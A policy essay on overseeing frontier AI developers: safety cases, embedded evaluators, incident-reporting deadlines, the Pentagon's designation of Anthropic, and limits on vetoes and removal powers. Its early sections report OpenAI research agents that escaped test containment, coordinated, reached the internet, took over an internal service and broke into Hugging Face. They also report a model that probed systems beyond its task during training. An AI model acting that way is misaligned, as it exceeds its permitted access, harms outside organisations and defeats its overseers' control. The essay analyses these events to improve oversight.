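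Before resuming tests on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to argue that agents couldn't reach the internet, that they couldn't coordinate, and that staff would quickly notice if either happened. The events of May and June contradicted the first two claims, and OpenAI wasn't running the monitoring that might have supported the third. A reviewer would only have needed to ask what would happen if the agents used another unknown flaw, without predicting which one.

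Safety cases for training are harder to write because nobody knows in advance what a model will learn. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. A case approved before training would not have predicted that. The developer would need to update the case as training went on, and stop training if certain behaviour became too common. OpenAI says it is setting such thresholds for itself. An outside reviewer could check that the thresholds are strict enough and that the company doesn't ignore them.

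Requiring approval for every experiment would be impractical. METR reports that OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. A reviewer could instead approve a category of test for several months, and require the developer to make a new case after a serious incident or when a much more capable model arrived. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to learn what safeguards they need, so a slow reviewer could leave a company knowing less about a model that its staff were already using.

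### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a developer could notice problems that never reach a formal review. OpenAI made a start in November by opening assessments to four outside organisations, and METR's investigation shows why the terms of such work matter. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates under investigation and excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own response and its planned repairs. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 short passages.

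METR says that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. It praises OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It also acknowledges that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it considered whether the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. The investigation is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but because of its scope it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's staff made good decisions.

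METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Interviews would be especially useful for oversight, because agents' transcripts can't show why a person restarted a test.

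Embedded evaluators should also have the right to take an urgent concern to the board's safety committee and to a regulator without asking management first. With that right, an evaluator who saw the alert of 27 June could have told someone with the authority to halt the tests. This wouldn't require giving evaluators a veto. They would also need good automated monitoring, and a way to check that it was working, because they couldn't watch everything themselves. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

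### Duties to report incidents

Reporting duties are cheaper than embedded evaluators and would cover developers that refuse to let outsiders in. California's current deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is 15 days, and the governor's expert panel wants 48 hours. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. If OpenAI had been required to report this, the report would have been due on 20 July under the 15-day rule, a week after the attack ended, or on 7 July under a 48-hour rule, the day the tests resumed. If the deadlines had run from the 27 June alert instead, they would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and 29 June.

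A shorter deadline would make no difference if the developer didn't have to report the incident. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The events of June and early July might not have qualified. The panel wants to expand reporting, and the most useful addition would be escapes that haven't hurt anyone. Officials would then receive more reports of trivial incidents, so the law would need a threshold, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or gaining administrator-level control.

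CalMatters reports that the panel also wants to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. The panel would let the government limit the use of AI to design AI, and would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research. These proposals directly address internal use, where a model can influence its successors even if no customer has access to it.

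A company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI learned of the attack partly through its victim, Hugging Face. The state should therefore also accept reports from affected organisations. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen credentials and other traces that each had found, and linked the break-in to OpenAI's escaped agents. An official who already had OpenAI's report of the escaped agents when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July might have asked several days earlier whether the two were connected.

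## Who appoints and restrains the overseers?

An overseer can misuse its powers. It might hold back a model because officials dislike the developer's politics, or dismiss a chief executive to win a concession unrelated to safety. The damage depends on which power the overseer has and who can stop it.

### Which power does more damage in the wrong hands?

A misused veto usually stops one model. The developer's customers notice immediately and can switch to a competitor, and a court or a later official can overturn the veto. A misused removal power can do harm for much longer if the overseer also chooses the successor, because a compliant chief executive would make later decisions as the overseer wished without further orders. The public would see the appointment but few of the decisions that resulted from it.

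The opposite view is that a veto is easier to abuse, because officials can use it quietly and often. A two-week hold can pass for routine caution, while dismissing the head of OpenAI makes headlines around the world. Officials may not even need a formal order, since hinting that testing could take longer may be enough. Outsiders still don't know what OpenAI changed before the public launch of GPT-5.6, so they would have had trouble telling if officials had requested something improper. The developer also has reason to keep quiet because it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

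An official who can delay every release can gain control over the company by doing so often. The official could demand that the developer change how its models answer political questions, or even that it find a more agreeable chief executive. A veto with no deadline and no duty to give reasons may therefore be worse than a power to dismiss people whose successors the company chooses. The most dangerous arrangement is the power to both dismiss and appoint. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation have both powers over directors, but each oversees only one company and neither can prosecute anyone. A government with both powers could use them on every developer.

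### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic change a policy, though it had no power to overturn the company's release decisions or replace the people who make them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic's terms banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and existing law wasn't ready for the surveillance that AI makes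 possible.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could expose the government to threats such as spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the technology of what he called a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

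Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for the armed forces when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know before a battle what the software won't do, and voters can hold a president, but not a software company, responsible for a war. These concerns gave the Pentagon good reason to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The lawsuits were about penalties that went much further than a change of supplier.

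Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the challenges. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the government in the first case, finding that it had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the law allowed. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Michael relied on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but the government later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin permanently blocked the designation, although the department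 could still choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The department did not have to show that Anthropic meant harm, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds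 safety limits into its product.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalty, while the appeals court found that the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the majority excused missing steps as harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If that is a fair account of the ruling, the right to a hearing is weakest when a company most needs it, after an official has already made up his mind.

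Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stays in force in the meantime. Anthropic asked the court in March to suspend it, but the judges refused in April because they were unwilling to manage how the Department of War obtains AI during an active military conflict, and considered the financial risk to one company relatively contained (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

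Michael also expects the government to use export controls again on companies that don't "cooperate". According to the Cato Institute, he claims the executive has a wide range of other tools. When the appeals court ruled, he wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. Officials may have good reasons to want cooperation on safety. But Michael had spent months negotiating with Anthropic over a military contract, and a company in that position can't easily tell whether a threat is about a dangerous model or the contract.

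The best reason to think that removal is a more dangerous power than a veto in a government's hands is that the government could use it to keep a company from suing. If the government had held a veto over releases in February, it could have blocked Anthropic's next model until the company gave in, but Anthropic's leaders would still have been in charge and could have sued, as they did. If the government could have dismissed those leaders and chosen their successors, it could have installed someone who accepted its terms and did not want to sue. The dismissed leaders might have sued over their own jobs, but they could not have sued on the company's behalf.

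### Four tests of independence

An overseer may face pressure from the government, the developer or both. Its ability to resist depends largely on who appoints it, who pays for it, how easily its members can be dismissed and where it gets its information. The table compares four kinds of overseer on these points.

| Overseer | Appointment | Financial ties to developers | Tenure | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
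| Government department | President, usually with the Senate's consent | Few, but the government is also a customer | President can dismiss its head | By law or by agreement with the developer |
| Trust that elects its own successors (Anthropic's) | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Trustees hold no stake | One-year terms | Right to ask, with exceptions |
| Company-funded board (Meta's Oversight Board) | The board itself, though Meta helped choose the first members | Meta pays, through a trust | Fixed terms | Submissions from Meta, users and the public |
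| Paid auditor | Developer | Developer pays its fees | Until the contract ends | Whatever the contract allows |

Yoshino and Lemos draw on their experience of the Oversight Board to propose strict rules for similar bodies in AI. Under their proposal, members would control who joins them, serve fixed and staggered terms, and lose their posts only for cause. The company could not take back its funding or penalise members for a ruling it dislikes. They also want members from many countries, since a model's effects cross borders. The body would have a duty to act so that it can't avoid hard cases.

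Yoshino and Lemos think Anthropic's trust falls short, partly because its agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms. The other trustees decide who stays, which limits the harm of short terms because the company can't remove a critic by itself. But a trustee who often disagrees with the others could be gone within a year, and a year is little time to learn how a developer works. Staggered terms of several years would be better.

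A trustee may also hope to work for the company later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January, and by November CalMatters was quoting him as Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that this affected his work as a trustee, but outsiders can't rule out that a trustee who expects a job offer will be gentler with the people who might make it. Anthropic could address this doubt by requiring a gap of a year or two between the two roles.

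An overseer may still depend on a company that can't take back the money it has given. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board in 2019, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Meta can't reclaim the money if it dislikes a ruling, but the Board depends on Meta to renew its funding when the money runs out. A levy on every large developer, at a rate set by law, would avoid this.

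Independence is also of limited use without a standard to apply. Yoshino and Lemos want one that the company can't change whenever it becomes inconvenient. They cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel, who objects that nobody can enforce the "constitution" Anthropic wrote to describe how Claude should behave, and that it doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users. An independent body that applied such a document could embarrass Anthropic but not bind it. If a body had binding powers but no fixed standard, developers would depend on its members' opinions.

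Auditors have the best access of the four and the weakest protection. METR's Rif Saurous said auditors face "soft pressure" because they need developers to "want to continue to work with us". An honest auditor who is unsure whether a weakness is serious may describe it more mildly, knowing that a harsh report could end the work and leave no outsider able to examine the next model. Auditors that take no payment still need developers to give them access.

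California's expert panel proposed letting the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or lacked the necessary skill. It also proposed that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Assigning auditors would probably help more, since a developer that can't choose its auditor has much less to offer in return for a favourable report.

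Pollution audits provide good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, so an AI auditor's work would be harder to recheck, but an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would face similar pressure.

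### Can Congress protect a federal regulator from the president?

For most of the past century, Congress could create a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this for most purposes on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Court upheld his power to do so, six to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to limit dismissals in this way. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the leaders of any agency that exercises it.

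An AI regulator would almost certainly exercise executive power as the Court understands it. The Court held that an agency does so when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", which includes writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in federal court. A commission that could order OpenAI to withhold a model would fit this description. A president could therefore dismiss a commissioner for refusing to block an unfriendly company's model or for insisting on blocking a friendly company's. The ruling already affects AI oversight, because the FTC is investigating leading developers.

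Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling as democratic, writing that only removable officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. His argument is reasonable for AI too. If an expert commission wrongly held back a medical model for a year, voters would want to be able to blame someone. But an election every four years is a poor check on a decision about one company, especially when nobody publishes the reasons.

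The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, five of the nine justices let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) traces the exception to the national banks that the founders set up outside the president's control. Congress could give an AI regulator the powers the Fed used against Wells Fargo, but without a similar history, the regulator's leaders probably couldn't have the same job security as Fed governors.

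Congress could still restrain a president by requiring a quorum or more than a simple majority for the commission to act. If the president's party held three of five seats, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside the party. But these rules also make it harder for the commission to act at all. A president who opposed regulation could dismiss enough commissioners to stop it from acting, and if developers didn't need approval to release models, the commission couldn't block any release.

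A better option is to give the final decision to a federal judge, whom the president can't dismiss. Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's consent, which is more attractive now than it would have been before June 2026, when Congress could still hope to create an independent commission. The ruling concerns only the president's powers, so states such as California could still give their own regulators fixed terms and protection from dismissal.

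### Limits on a veto and on removal

Because officials can use a veto quietly, the law should first make them put it in writing. They should state the danger, the evidence for it and the change that would end the hold. The developer should get these reasons at once, and the public should get them once the weakness is fixed. Officials could avoid every other limit by phoning a company with an informal request, so they should also have to record such requests, including ones the company accepts voluntarily, and publish them after a few months.

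A hold should also lapse, perhaps after two weeks, unless a judge upholds it, as under Anthropic's June framework. The judge should see the confidential evidence and be able to question the government's experts, because otherwise courts tend to decide national security cases by how much they trust the officials. Congress could add that a hold lapses if officials skip a required step, even if that step would not have changed their minds. In a real emergency, the hold could take effect before the developer responds, but officials should hear from the developer within days.

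A public authority should have to do more to remove a company's leader, and the Court's treatment of Cook offers a model. She was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before her dismissal, though perhaps only in writing. The Court did not fully define "cause", but it set a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Hiding test results from a regulator would clearly be cause for removing a chief executive, but criticising the president would not.

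Cook could stay in office while the courts considered her case. A chief executive accused of releasing dangerous models could also stay, with less risk, if the overseer can halt releases as well as remove executives. The overseer could stop the model that day and allow a month for the hearing.

The authority should be able to reject a successor only for failing published standards of honesty and competence, and should have no other say in the choice. British bank regulators have a similar power. There still needs to be a right of appeal, because an authority that kept rejecting candidates could eventually get the one it wanted.

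Not all of these limits would suit a private trust. Anthropic's trustees have to choose directors, and if they had to prove misconduct, they could not replace a director in whom they had lost confidence. They could still tell a director why they were considering a replacement, listen to the answer and publish their reasons afterwards. Stockholders and the public could then judge whether the trustees had acted to protect Anthropic's mission or had preferred someone more agreeable.
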